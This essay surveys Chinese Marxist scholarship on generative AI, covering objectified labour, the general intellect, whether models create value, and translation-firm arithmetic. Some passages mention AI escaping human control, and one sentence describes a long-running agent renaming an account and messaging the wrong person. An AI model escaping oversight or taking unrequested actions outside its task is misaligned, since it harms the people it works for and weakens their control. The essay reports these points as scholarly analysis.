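# Chinese Marxist Readings of Generative AI: Labour, Capital, Alienation and Control

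## Marx's terms and the Chinese scholars who apply them to AI

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, scholars in China have built up a literature that uses Karl Marx's concepts to interpret generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request). Most of them work at universities or state research institutes, where Marxism is official doctrine as well as a field of study. They ask whose work goes into a chatbot, whether it creates economic value, who should own it and what it does to the people who use it. Many also ask whether foreign-trained models threaten the political values that the Communist Party of China promotes.

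Their arguments rest on a few terms that Marx developed with spinning mills and steam engines in mind. The terms come from the *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844*, the *Grundrisse* (notebooks from 1857–58) and *Capital* (first volume published in 1867), the only one of the three that Marx meant to publish.

### Value, labour and capital

A loaf of bread has a use value because it feeds someone. In the opening chapter of *Capital*, Marx distinguishes this usefulness from the loaf's value, which is the labour time socially necessary to make it. That is the time a worker of average skill needs with the equipment normal for the period, so a clumsy baker who spends three hours on an ordinary loaf has not made it more valuable. Something can also be useful without having value in Marx's sense. Air is an example, since nobody has to produce it, and an AI system's answer could in principle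 be another.

Most economists outside the Marxist tradition reject the labour theory of value, and Marxists disagree about it among themselves. In *Contemporary Marxisms*, Teso (2026) surveyed 37 currents of present-day Marxist thought and found an unresolved dispute over how far the theory can be extended before it has to be abandoned.

Living labour is the work the baker is doing now at the table. The oven embodies past work, which Marx calls "objectified labour" in the *Grundrisse*. In *Capital* he prefers "dead labour", and compares capital to a vampire that lives by sucking living labour. The two terms refer to the same thing, but "dead" also conveys that the oven bakes nothing until a worker uses it.

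In *Capital*, Marx also distinguishes constant capital from variable capital. Suppose the owner of the bakery spends 200 yuan a day on flour, fuel and wear to the oven, and 160 yuan on the baker's wage. The baker's work adds 320 yuan of value, so the bread is worth 520 yuan. The 200 yuan is constant capital, because its value passes into the bread without growing. The 160 yuan wage is variable capital, because the labour it buys adds more value than it cost. The 160 yuan left after both costs is surplus value, which the owner keeps.

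Marx argued that a machine such as a baker's oven, however ingenious, can pass on to its product only the value it already contains. Chinese economists disagree about whether this also holds for a machine that takes over some of the baker's thinking.

### Objectification and alienation

When a baker makes a loaf or writes down a recipe, a human ability becomes an object in the world. Marx calls this objectification in the 1844 *Manuscripts*, and he does not criticise it, since people cannot live without it. Alienation occurs when the product becomes a foreign power that rules its makers. Suppose the owner of the bakery collects the baker's recipes and timings in a manual, then uses it to set a faster quota and hire cheaper staff. The recipes are the same, but the owner now controls them and uses them for a different purpose. Marx also applies the idea of alienation to the work itself and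 to people's relations with one another.

Marx accused the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel of conflating objectification with alienation, and the Hungarian Marxist György Lukács admitted late in life that he had done the same in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). This mistake is easy to make about AI. "This model contains human knowledge" is a claim about objectification. The claim that "this model alienates people from their knowledge" needs a further premise about who controls the model and what its operation does to them.

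### Making a large model

"Large model" (*da moxing*) is the usual Chinese term for systems like those behind ChatGPT or its Chinese rival DeepSeek. Developers start by collecting an enormous amount of text, including books, websites, computer code and forum posts, much of it by people who wrote it for other purposes. Software cuts the text into short pieces called tokens. A neural network, which starts as a large set of adjustable numbers with random values, predicts each next token, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. After trillions of tokens, these numbers, called the model's weights, capture enough of the patterns in the text for the network to continue almost any passage plausibly.

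Further training turns the model into an assistant. Contractors write sample answers and rank competing ones, and developers use this feedback to adjust the weights towards the kind of answer people preferred. They also train newer models on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can mark, and on text that other models generated. All of this runs on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, as does every reply once the model is in service. Replying does not normally change the weights. For a Marxist, the labour in a chatbot is therefore spread among the people who wrote the training text, the contractors, the engineers, and the workers who make the chips and keep the data centres running.

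### Marxism as a university discipline

Most of the Chinese scholars who apply Marx's terms to AI hold posts in a discipline that the state created to study and teach Marxism. Marxist theory has been a "first-level discipline" since 2005, which gives it the same administrative rank as sociology. Its subfields are the basic principles of Marxism, the history of its development, its adaptation to China, Marxism abroad, ideological and political education, and modern Chinese history. In *Research on Several Important Issues in the Development of Marxist Theory Disciplines*, Xin Xiangyang, dean of the School of Marxism at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, describes the discipline's functions as both academic and ideological, and gives it a "combative role" against anti-Marxist currents of thought. Given Xin's position, this is close to an official self-description. Xin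 also complains that research sites are "numerous but not strong", that their work is too similar, and that some specialists are talking to themselves.

The Academy of Marxism is the central institution in this field. It is part of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main research body for the humanities and social sciences. According to Marxism Research Network's *An Introduction to the Academy of Marxism, Chinese Academy of Social Sciences*, it employs 119 professional staff in 19 research offices and takes on tasks from the Party's Central Committee every year. It also sponsors *Marxism Research* (*Makesi zhuyi yanjiu*), a leading journal in the field.

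Most universities of any size now have a school of Marxism too. A reliable total is hard to find. Rate Of Return, an account on an investors' website, gives 1,929 schools in 2024, up from somewhat over 100 in 2012, without giving a source. If the 2024 figure is right, about three in five institutions have a school, based on the total from the education ministry's list reported in Xinhua's *Chinese mainland has 3,117 institutions of higher learning* (2024). An elite tier is better documented. Fang Bing's *全国重点马克思主义学院建设* (2024) studies 42 "national key" schools.

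These schools provide the teachers for the political theory courses that every student must take. China had more than 100,000 such teachers, full-time and part-time, in November 2020, nearly 60 per cent more than in 2015, according to ministry figures in CCAS's *Number of Political and Ideological Theory Teachers Rises as China Lays Stress*. The official standard for the schools, *普通高等学校马克思主义学院建设标准* (2023), gives each university's Party secretary primary responsibility for its school, and requires the secretary and the president each to hold at least one working meeting there every academic year.

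Research funding has also grown. MacroPolo, an American think tank, counted 503 projects under the National Social Science Fund in 1993 and 5,463 in 2020. "Marxism and scientific socialism" was among the three of the fund's 23 disciplines that grew fastest in percentage terms after Xi Jinping became Party leader in 2012. The expansion has critics abroad, such as Ming Xia, a political scientist in New York, who told the Financial Times (2022) that the Marxism degree exists to train "thought police". That may be a fair description of parts of the curriculum, but not of the research, which includes close textual work on Marx and real disagreement about value and machines. Measuring how far official incentives influence the choice of topics would require counting publications.

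Some of the textual work is done outside the schools of Marxism. Fudan University in Shanghai dates its Marxist tradition to 1920, when Chen Wangdao, later its president, made the first complete Chinese translation of the *Communist Manifesto*, according to the university's *Schools & Departments A-Z* (2019). Besides its school of Marxism, Fudan has a Center for Contemporary Marxism Abroad, a key research base of the education ministry, where philosophers read European and American Marxists.

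### Shared words, different purposes

The Academy of Marxism has separate offices for Marxist political economy, Marxist philosophy, Western Marxism and ideological and political education. Scholars from all these fields write about AI in a shared vocabulary, but they often ask different questions.

Political economists treat the trained model as dead labour, a means of production with a cost, and ask what it contributes to value, wages and profit. Philosophers of technology care more about whether the model could ever be a subject (*zhuti*), a being that sets its own ends and changes the world through practice, or whether it remains a tool whose effects depend on its owner.

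Zhu and Gao, in *From Industrial Machines to Interpretive Machines*, trace that second possibility to Soviet textbooks of the 1930s, which took from *Capital* the distinction between machinery and its capitalist application. In the textbooks' reading, machinery is neutral and the social system causes the harm, so a socialist state can keep the equipment and change the ownership. Early Western Marxists, including Lukács, denied that machinery is neutral. Zhu and Gao's best evidence against neutrality is the American historian David Noble's study of numerically controlled machine tools, which follow coded instructions instead of a machinist's hand. Noble found that the technology appealed to capital partly because it weakened skilled workers' control over production, and that engineers built this preference in without noticing. If Noble is right, that preference would remain in the design after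 a change of owner.

Scholars of Western Marxism supply much of this material, including the Italian debates on the "general intellect", Marx's phrase for society's accumulated knowledge once it works as a productive force in machinery. Lan Jiang's *Foreign Marxism Research from the Perspective of China's Independent Knowledge System* reviews forty years of the field and lists achievements in critical theory, contemporary capitalism, ecological Marxism, post-colonialism and cultural studies. A survey of the field on the Marxism Research Network finds a consensus that research on overseas Marxism should better serve the development of Marxism in China.

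Specialists in ideological and political education do more practical work. Liu Shulin (2026), in *思想政治教育学科在新时代的新发展和创新趋势*, dates their discipline to 1984 and credits it with an irreplaceable role in the Party's ideological work. They write about classrooms, and by "subject" they often mean the student, whom the teacher should treat as an active participant. They worry that a chatbot will weaken the teacher's guidance or teach students the wrong values. AI is now a routine topic in the discipline. Cui Xueqin (2026), in *全国高校马克思主义理论学科第83次学科论坛*, reports that the discipline's national forum in Hefei in June 2026 had ideological education in the age of AI on its programme, next to the training of scientists and the lessons of China's nuclear weapons project.

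### Liu Haijun's three paradoxes

Chinese scholars were already applying this vocabulary to AI before ChatGPT was released. In August 2021, fifteen months before the release, *Marxism Research* published Liu Haijun's *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* (roughly, "The civilising role of AI and the paradoxes of its development"). Liu is a professor at the School of Marxism of Tianjin Normal University, which became a key school in August 2019, according to the encyclopaedia entry *National Key School of Marxism*. The article cites earlier work, including a 2020 paper on AI and "new alienation" and a 2018 paper on whether the proletariat will become a useless class.

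"Civilising" echoes Marx's remark that capital, despite its brutality, has a civilising side, and Liu argues that AI has one too. Marx analysed the machine as a motor, a transmission and a working tool. Liu adds a fourth part, an intelligent control device, and concludes that workers no longer need to stand beside the machine. Production then takes less labour time, and Marx thought people need this freed time to develop their abilities for their own sake.

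Liu uses "paradox" to mean that the same technology produces two opposite results at once. AI raises productivity but puts people out of work, and it multiplies wealth but widens the gap between rich and poor. It also strengthens humanity's position as subject in relation to nature while leaving people under the rule of things they made.

Liu attributes all three to ownership. Having no work is harmless if one still has an income, but under private ownership most people's income depends on being hired, and capitalists hire only where they can get surplus value. Capitalists also benefit from a pool of unemployed people, who hold down wages and are available when trade picks up. So when machinery saves hours of work, the result for workers is unemployment rather than leisure. Inequality arises in a similar way. As firms spend more on machines relative to labour, demand for labour falls and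 the returns go to the owners. Wages, meanwhile, have to be high enough to keep workers alive but not so high that they can afford to stop working.

This is a coherent account of why labour-saving technology can hurt workers, but the evidence is weaker. Liu repeats a 2016 World Economic Forum forecast of job losses over the next five years without checking it, although that period had ended by 2021. A Chinese estimate that AI will affect about 77 per cent of China's workforce within two decades, or 66 per cent excluding farming, is a bigger problem. Liu maintains that machines threaten jobs only under capitalist private ownership, but never explains which owners would be doing the damage in China.

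The paradox of the subject includes the fear that AI will replace or destroy humanity. Liu discusses this fear at length, from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "intelligence explosion" to the warnings of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Liu's reply starts from Marx's observation that a spinning machine is just a machine and becomes capital only within certain social relations. Liu argues that a robot has no interests of its own and so cannot have a conflict of interest with people. It would need consciousness to want to enslave or exterminate anyone, and consciousness is a social phenomenon that machines lack. Liu concludes that the apparent threat from intelligent machines comes from people threatening each other as competition between capitals intensifies.

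Yet in the same pages Liu makes one of this literature's starkest statements about loss of control. Once capital uses AI as a means to profit, Liu writes, the probability that the technology escapes control "tends to infinity". The phrase can't be literally true of a probability, but Liu clearly means that AI becomes a demon its conjurers can no longer command, and that it could bring humanity to ruin. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that only robots under somebody's control can come into conflict with people. If nobody controls the demon, the danger is no longer only that one person will use a machine against another. Liu quotes Hawking's view that AI's long-term impact depends on whether anyone can control it at all, but responds with a theory of who should own it.

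Liu's remedy is public ownership, and Liu thinks history is heading there anyway. Liu argues that private property has always rested on the scarcity of some means of labour: human bodies under slavery, land under feudalism, machinery under capitalism. On this account, intelligent production rests on science, which any number of people can share, so only patents and monopolies keep it scarce. The argument fits chips and electricity poorly, and anyone who trains a large model has to buy a lot of both.

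Liu still thought of AI largely as factory automation. The article cites a forecast by the consultancy Accenture about AI in general, but most of the productivity studies it cites concern industrial robots, and the future it describes is a factory with no people in it. It does not mention training text or the people who wrote it.

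## Large language models as stored human labour

By the spring of 2024, training text, which Liu Haijun's article leaves out, had become central to the discussion. Xiao Feng (2024), in *基于马克思对象化劳动理论的人工智能大模型探究* (roughly, "An inquiry into large AI models based on Marx's theory of objectified labour"), treats a large model as past human work that has taken a fixed form. Xiao is a professor at the School of Marxism of South China University of Technology in Guangzhou, and *Marxism Research* published the article in its fourth issue of that year. He applies Marx's concept of objectified labour to the model in four steps, then explains where he thinks the concept has to change.

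### A product that becomes a tool

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx describes labour as movement in the worker that comes to rest in the product. A blacksmith forges, and the product is a forging. People may then consume the product, as they do bread, or use it as dead labour in further production, as a baker uses an oven.

Xiao first treats the model as a product that contains the work of architecture designers, software engineers, scientists, data labellers and model trainers, as well as the workers who produce the chips. Their tasks range from collecting data to "alignment", which means training a model to behave as its developers want. He also includes users, because traces of their work end up in the model.

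Xiao writes that a model can take in the text of the entire internet, and he calls the result a crystallisation of human wisdom. But his list of workers leaves out the people who wrote that text. He refers to their work as "data" and "human knowledge", which makes it sound like a raw material. This is a strange gap in a theory of labour, because most of what a chatbot can talk about comes from these people. Labour can be objectified without a wage, as when a baker writes down a recipe at home. The same applies to someone who answered a question on a forum in 2011, even though they were not working for an AI company.

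Xiao's second step is to treat the model as a tool. It returns to the labour process when somebody uses it to write, calculate or plan. Hardly anyone "consumes" a model in any other way, so the product is usually also a tool. Xiao compares it to a midwife who helps users deliver their own ideas. He argues that the work goes faster because a huge quantity of past labour enters it at once.

Xiao describes how the model gathers this labour by borrowing Marx's remark that means of production appear only as absorbers of as much living labour as possible. Xiao uses the remark to praise the capacity of a training dataset, but Marx was writing about exploitation, in which the factory's equipment serves to draw labour out of the workers so that the owner's capital grows.

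### The general intellect

Xiao's third step is to call the large model the present-day form of the "general intellect". The phrase comes from a passage in Marx's *Grundrisse* that a later editor named *The Fragment on Machines*. Marx argues there that the result of using a tool depends on the worker's skill and strength, whereas an automatic machine has the skill built in. He calls the machine "the virtuoso", and the worker's job is to supervise it and prevent interruptions.

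Marx describes two ways that skill gets into machines. In advanced industry, engineers design machines from the laws of mechanics and chemistry. More often, employers divide a job into simpler and simpler motions until a mechanism can take over each one. Either way, knowledge that belonged to a trade or to society ends up in equipment a firm owns, and the firm pays nothing for the general scientific progress behind it. To the workers, this knowledge now looks like a power of the machine.

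Marx writes that the growth of machinery shows how far society's knowledge has become a productive force in its own right, and how far the general intellect controls the conditions of social life. He expects this to undermine capitalism. Once output depends more on the state of science than on hours worked, the human being becomes a "watchman and regulator" standing beside the production process, and labour time no longer makes sense as the measure of wealth.

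The phrase "general intellect" offers limited support for reading large language models as stored human labour, since it comes from a draft and Marx used it only once. Pasquinelli (2019), in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, notes that it appears in English in the *Grundrisse* and traces it to the utopian socialist William Thompson, who wrote in 1824 of the "general intellect of the whole community". Pasquinelli argues that Marx replaced it with the "collective worker" in *Capital*. Spence, in *Marx against Marx*, argues that the *Grundrisse* passage is mainly about fixed capital (long-lasting equipment such as machinery) and that it treats labour and value too narrowly.

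For Xiao, a large model deserves the name because it both stores knowledge and acts as a think tank that suggests what to do. In his view, a person who writes with its help has an army of experts behind them. He supports this with another remark by Marx, that reproducing science takes far less labour than producing it did. A student can learn in an afternoon a theorem that took someone years to work out. Xiao thinks a model shortens the time further, because the user can apply the result without first learning it.

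Liu Fangxi (2025), in *自动社会机械大脑* ("The automatic social mechanical brain"), reaches a similar view by comparing instruments. Liu Fangxi works at the Institute of Literature of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and gives writing an unusually large part in the story. On this account, people have had three instruments for producing intelligence:

| Instrument | Part of a living body? | Social rather than individual? | Works automatically? |
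|---|---|---|---|
| Individual brain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Writing, mathematics and other symbols | No | Yes | No |
| Computer running AI | No | Yes | Yes |

A large model, which developers build from text gathered across the internet, can automatically combine existing texts into a new one. With a library, a person has to read the books and do this. Liu Fangxi compares the change to the age of steam, saying that computers are now taking over the skill of handling symbols as machines then took over the skill of handling physical tools.

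Liu Fangxi's scheme clearly distinguishes a chatbot from an encyclopaedia, but its test of intelligence is too broad. Liu counts a computer as intelligent because it automatically turns disordered information into an ordered product, which a program that sorts a list of names alphabetically also does.

Liu Fangxi concludes that AI remains human intelligence, because society is as human as any individual, and that the threat comes from the few people who monopolise it through big capital. The first claim is reasonable as an account of where a model's abilities come from, but their origin doesn't determine how the model will behave.

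Chen Junkun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Realization of General Intelligence*, goes further than either of them and denies that knowledge becomes inert when people build it into a machine. Chen is an assistant researcher at Fudan University, and the essay appeared in *Marxism Research* and on the Marxism Research Network. Marx describes the machine as a virtuoso with "a soul of its own", and Chen takes this to mean that the general intellect can be active in objectified form and exist independently of people. On this reading, AI is the contemporary form of the general intellect and potentially a subject. Later in the essay, Chen concedes that intelligent behaviour may not amount to possessing general intellect and that it may be too early to call AI a subject.

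The quotation only weakly supports the bolder claim. In Marx's full sentence, the machine's soul consists of the mechanical laws acting through it. This reads more like irony about a factory than a theory of living machines. Marx also writes that machinery makes workers dependent only when it serves as capital and they work for wages. Chen knows this, and criticises other interpreters for forgetting the social relations in the passage.

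Liu Fangxi and Chen also both rely on a double meaning of "general". Liu Fangxi identifies the general intellect with the "general intelligence" of AI research, and Chen connects it with artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most mental tasks. In AI research, "general" describes the range of things one system can do. Thompson's general intellect was general because it belonged to a whole community, which could have a great deal of it even if no single member was good at everything. A large model is arguably general in both senses, but evidence that it is general in one sense isn't evidence that it is general in the other.

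Near the end of the passage, Marx also places society's knowledge in people's heads, and says that from the standpoint of production these people are themselves a kind of fixed capital. Te Li (2026), in *From Classic Labor to the Labor of the 'General Intellect'*, uses "general intellect" for the living work of researchers, inventors, artists and teachers, and expects such work to become the primary form of labour. If the term can cover both knowledge stored in machines and living work, a large model holds part of the general intellect, and the people who correct its mistakes hold another part.

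Xiao's fourth step goes back to the 1844 *Manuscripts*, where Marx compares the products of industry to an open book of human powers. Xiao argues that people have put their ability to understand, reason and converse into the model, so it is a mirror in which they can recognise themselves. He regards this as a new kind of freedom, but does not discuss who owns the model. Wen Xu, a Marxist at Fudan who also describes large models as objectified labour, addresses ownership in *对象化数智劳动* (roughly, "Objectified digital and intelligent labour", 2025) and finds a contradiction between the model's public character as infrastructure and its private monopoly.

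### Xiao's four revisions

Xiao also proposes four changes to Marx's theory to account for large models, two of them modest. He writes that objectified labour used to mean goods, whereas a large model is chiefly a service, because users pay for answers and never see the servers. Objectified labour also used to take a material form and now takes a digital one, which works the same way on a phone as on a laptop. Xiao concedes that data needs a physical carrier, so the digital form is a variety of the material one.

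Neither selling the use of a model as a service nor copying it easily would have troubled Marx much. Railways already sold a service that depended on heavy equipment. Easy copying is newer, since copying a model's weights takes almost no labour, while each new oven takes a builder's time. This difference matters more for the question of value than for the idea of stored labour.

The third revision is bolder, because Xiao finds life in the large model, whereas Marx thought of objectified labour as static. Xiao accepts that the weights are fixed once training ends, yet he also writes that the model keeps learning from its conversations, adjusts its own parameters and evolves. Replying does not normally change the weights, so engineers have to train a new version to incorporate any lessons from the conversations. The improvement is real, but much of it is the work of those engineers. Xiao says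 something similar in his conclusion, where he writes that "self-evolution" happens through people using the model, not apart from them.

Finally, Xiao argues that large language models blur the line between dead and living labour. A user's prompts shape the text that a model produces, so the text is a joint product, and nobody can separate the two contributions. The prompts may then become training data, which turns the user's living labour into dead labour. He also compares a chatbot with an in-person tutor, who does living labour, and a textbook, which contains objectified labour, and argues that the chatbot has something of both. He then imagines a model on a chip in someone's brain, whose work would be as hard to separate from the person's own as a powered exoskeleton's work is from its wearer's.

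All living labour turns into objectified labour sooner or later, so reusing prompts doesn't blur the distinction between them. The exoskeleton example weakens his case, because an engineer could work out the motor's share of the effort from the battery. The comparison with the tutor is the strongest of these arguments, since a textbook can't notice that a reader has misunderstood it.

Xiao places this in a longer history in which machines take over one human function after another. Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025) describe a similar process less enthusiastically in *人工智能时代劳动解放的限度与效度* ("The limits and validity of labour emancipation in the age of AI"), arguing that AI is leaving less room for living labour and producing new forms of alienation.

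### A new subject or a dead thing

The fourth revision leads Xiao to suggest that once a model's capacity for learning has developed far enough, one could regard it as a "new type of subject" that performs living labour. He thinks the replies of existing chatbots already go beyond dead labour and look more like "silicon-based labour". On the next page he says that a model that no human uses is a "dead thing" without value or meaning, however much knowledge it contains.

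The two statements might describe the model at different times, as a dead thing now and a subject later, although Xiao already treats current chatbots as partly subjects. He also suggests that the person and the model together form a "mixed subject", which would make the statements compatible but doesn't explain what the model contributes that a very good tool would not.

Whether a model needs a human to use it is a poor test of whether it is dead labour. A junior clerk may also wait for an assignment, but the clerk's work is still living labour. Marx distinguishes human labour by its purpose. A bee may build better cells than some architects, but even the worst architect has the building in mind first and holds to that purpose while working. To show that a model performs living labour, Xiao would need an argument about purpose, but he points instead to the flexibility and liveliness of its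 conversation.

Other scholars take firmer positions. In *From "Technological Empowerment" to "Human-Machine Integration"*, Wu and Li (2025) attribute to large models intentionality, autonomy and a capacity to increase value. In *从大工业到大模型* ("From large industry to large models"), Wen Xu (2025) holds that a model is neither an independent creator of value nor an autonomous subject. The disagreement has economic consequences because, in Marx's theory, anything that performed living labour would create new value.

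### Whose labour is in a legal memo

Suppose a small firm in Chengdu offers to renew an employee's expiring three-year contract at lower pay, and the employee refuses. The manager asks a chatbot for a one-page memo on whether the firm owes severance. In less than a minute, the chatbot produces a memo concluding that under China's Labour Contract Law the firm owes a month's wages for each year worked, because the offer was on worse terms.

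Much of the labour in this answer was done before the model was built. Legislators and their staff drafted the rule, judges applied it, lawyers wrote guides to it, and employees described their own disputes online. Xiao's list omits these people, but without their text the model could not have answered a question about severance. The people Xiao does list turned that text into a working system. Contractors who ranked sample answers may be responsible for the memo's tidy headings and closing advice to consult a lawyer.

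Technicians at the data centre and the power station are also working as the memo appears. So is the manager, who chooses which facts to mention and then reads the result. If the manager leaves out the pay cut, the memo may well reach the opposite conclusion, since a firm that offers the same terms and is refused normally owes nothing. Xiao makes this point about prompts.

The rule must still be applied to this employee, a step that falls between the old labour and the manager's. A book of legal forms would leave that step to the reader, and a junior lawyer would do it as living labour and charge for it. Here a computation does it, and the manager is the only person thinking about the employee. Xiao would answer that the model is releasing the stored abilities of many lawyers. The memo is new, but that does not refute him, since a spinning machine also makes new thread. However, a spinning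 machine repeats one operation, whereas the memo has to change with the facts. If the model is a store of labour, it must therefore store ways of applying rules as well as the rules themselves, which makes it more like Marx's virtuoso than like a library.

Trying to calculate each person's share would be hopeless. Removing the statute and every text that discusses it from the training data would probably make the answer wrong, while removing a single forum post would probably leave it the same. Xiao concludes from joint products of this kind that the line between dead and living labour is fading. The same reasoning would remove the distinction in a bakery, since nobody can taste which part of a loaf came from the oven and which from the baker. Marx himself remarks that the taste of porridge doesn't reveal who grew the oats. His distinction concerns who is working now and what earlier work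 they are using, which is fairly clear for every person involved in the memo. The only doubt is whether the computation counts as work.

Mistakes are harder to explain as stored labour. Marx observes that people forget who made their tools until a tool fails, as when a blunt knife reminds them of the cutler. Suppose the memo cites a court ruling that doesn't exist. No judge decided the case and no clerk recorded it, so the citation contains no legal work. The people most closely connected to the error are the developers, who trained a network to continue text plausibly, and the manager, if they didn't check the memo. Xiao knows that models make things up, and he gives users the job of correcting the errors, which is living labour.

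### Agents that work for days

Xiao's view that living labour has to activate a model goes back to *Capital*, where Marx writes that living labour must rouse machines and materials from their "death-sleep". In 2024 this fairly described a chatbot, which answered a question and then stopped until the user asked another. By 2026 developers had built agents that run for much longer without a new prompt. An agent is a model running in a loop, in which it uses software tools, receives the results and selects its next step.

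*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran for ten days and reproduced a published result in reinforcement learning, a way of training software by reward. It consulted a human about two dozen times. Starting such a run can take very little effort. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) set the length of a job by adding a single instruction, which asked for anything from about a minute to several days of work. On their benchmark of 222 tasks, they found that OpenAI's Astra kept to the requested time while Anthropic's Fable did not.

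Agents are also taking on larger jobs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an estimate that the longest tasks agents complete half the time have doubled in length about every seven months since 2019, measured by how long the work would take a person. At that rate, the length grows more than a thousandfold in six years. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", which a news report listed in *The Agent Board* (2026) calls "always-on AI agent coworkers".

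Whether these agents refute Xiao depends on what he means by activation. If he means that a person has to keep the work going, the ten-day run is a counterexample. If a person only has to start it, his premise survives, since people wrote the instruction and answered the two dozen queries, a role that Marx's "watchman and regulator" describes well. But one agent can start another, and on this weaker reading every agent in the chain meets the condition as long as a human started the first one, so the premise can no longer show that any of them is a dead thing.

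Activation could also mean that someone has to use the result. Marx writes that yarn which nobody weaves is wasted cotton. A reproduced experiment that no one reads is wasted in the same way, however long the agent worked on it. This reading is the easiest to defend given the new agents, but it is about usefulness, and Xiao's phrase "dead thing" also suggests inactivity. An unused spindle sits still and rusts, but an agent can keep sending messages while being of no use to anyone. In the main example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, and only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the system.

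The ten-day run also bears on Xiao's claim that large models are dynamic. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* reports that the agent's weights never changed, but it accumulated notes, none of them written by a person, and the early notes affected what it did later. This is better evidence that dead labour can be dynamic than anything Xiao had in 2024.

### Models trained on the output of models

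Developers also train models on text that no person wrote, which challenges the idea that a model stores human labour. Marxists can reply that a lathe made with another lathe is still a product of labour, because people built and operate the first one. Chen quotes Marx's observation that large-scale industry had to begin producing machines by means of machines. Marx also points out that corn enters its own production as seed, and that seemingly natural crops and farm animals result from many generations of human breeding. If developers train a second model on a million practice questions generated by a first, those questions are something like seed corn.

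The reply is convincing when the second model learns to imitate the first, because the patterns still come from human writing. It is less convincing when developers train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and training reinforces the attempts that pass, which may include methods that no person has written down.

In 2017 Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and without any human games, and went on to beat one of the strongest chess programs of the time. It was a product of human labour, since people wrote it and built its chips, but it was hardly a store of human chess knowledge, because almost none had gone into it. Xiao treats being a product of human labour and being a store of human knowledge as the same thing. That does little harm when the subject is a chatbot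 trained mainly on human text, but it does more as models learn increasingly from their own attempts, marked automatically.

Liu Fangxi calls AI human intelligence because it rests on symbols that people have accumulated over the centuries. This argument fits large models, which still begin with those symbols. Even a new proof uses notation that mathematicians invented. AlphaZero is a bigger problem for the argument, because its developers gave it only the rules of chess and it learned to play without any other human knowledge of the game.

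## Whether generative AI creates value

Chinese Marxists usually argue that a large model performs no living labour and so creates no new value. They accept that a chatbot's output is useful and that a firm can make money from it, but they attribute its value to human labour. In *Research on Labor Theory of Value in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Yu (2024) trace Chinese economists' replies to the claim that "machines create value" back to the 1980s and find no consensus on several major points.

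### The majority argument

Fan (2024), in *Autonomous Labor or Automatic Production*, gives a compact version of the majority view. With Marx's account of machinery filled in, the argument runs:

- Only living human labour creates value.
- Generative AI is an intelligent machine, not an intelligent person.
- A machine passes on the value already in it and adds none.
- Generative AI therefore creates use value, but neither value nor surplus value.

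The conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on the word "human" in the opening premise. That word excludes AI because AI is a machine, however well it translates or programs. Without it, someone could still ask whether a machine might labour.

The usual defence of the premise starts from Marx's distinction between concrete and abstract labour. Marx calls baking and translating concrete labour insofar as they are different activities with different results. But when people exchange bread for translations, through money, they treat both activities as portions of society's total labour. Marx calls this common aspect abstract labour, and he counts only this as value. Yu Tianyu (2025), in *人工智能挑战背景下马克思劳动价值论时代化审思* (roughly, "Rethinking Marx's labour theory of value under the challenge of AI"), argues that people who expect AI to create value confuse the two. AI changes the concrete task,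 so a translator now instructs and corrects a machine but still contributes abstract labour. Cheng (2026), in *On the Commodification of Labor Power*, replies in the same way to a "knowledge theory of value", arguing that knowledge may matter more in production than it used to without becoming the source of value.

This explains how value can persist when people's work changes, but not why the total has to exclude machines. Yu adds that AI is a product of human labour and can't create itself, but being a product of labour can't disqualify a machine from creating value. The same is largely true of a worker's ability to work, which takes food, housing and schooling to produce. Marx knew this, and still held that workers create more value than their upkeep costs.

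On the claim that AI passes on old value, each answer a model gives carries part of the value of the labour used to develop it. If that labour was worth a billion yuan and the model gives ten billion answers before its developers retire it, each answer carries a tenth of a yuan of old value, plus the value of the electricity and the wear on the chips. Wen (2025), in *From Large Industry to Large Models*, describes the model this way, treating its core architecture as fixed capital and its constantly renewed data as circulating capital, which a firm uses up and replaces as a bakery does flour. Wen considers the high added value of large models deceptive because it consists of this old value and the new value that digital workers add.

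But Marx measures a thing's value by the labour needed to reproduce it now, and copying a model's weights takes almost none. On a strict reading, the tenth of a yuan falls to almost nothing once anyone can copy the model, leaving only the value of the chips and electricity. If a developer can still charge more, the extra comes from controlling access to the model and doesn't measure the labour that went into it.

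### A translation firm adopts AI

Marx writes the value of a product as c + v + s, for constant capital, variable capital (wages) and surplus value. A firm might employ four translators who produce 1,000 pages a month. Each earns 10,000 yuan and adds 20,000 yuan of value, so surplus value equals wages. The firm also uses up 40,000 yuan of office space, computers and software. The pages are therefore worth 40,000 + 40,000 + 40,000 = 120,000 yuan.

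The firm then replaces three of the translators with an AI service that costs 10 a month. The fourth stays to correct the drafts, and output remains at 1,000 pages.

| Situation | c | v | Profit | Price | Profit as a share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 | 50% |
| One firm adopts AI | 50 | 10 | 60 | 120 | 100% |
| All firms adopt AI | 50 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 17% |
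| No translators left | 53 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 0% |

The early adopter pays 60 and still sells at 120, because the price reflects the labour that most firms still need. Of its profit of 60, only 10 is the ordinary surplus from the remaining translator. Marx calls the other 50 extra surplus value. His interpreters dispute whether the translator's unusually productive labour creates it or whether the firm draws it from other people's labour through the market. On either reading, the extra surplus value disappears when rivals adopt the same service, because less labour is then socially necessary for a page and the price falls to 70. Although every owner has acted sensibly, each now makes a profit of 10, a quarter of what it made before adopting the service.

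In the last row, replacing the fourth translator is assumed to cost as much as replacing each of the others. Without living labour there is no surplus value, so the price covers only costs.

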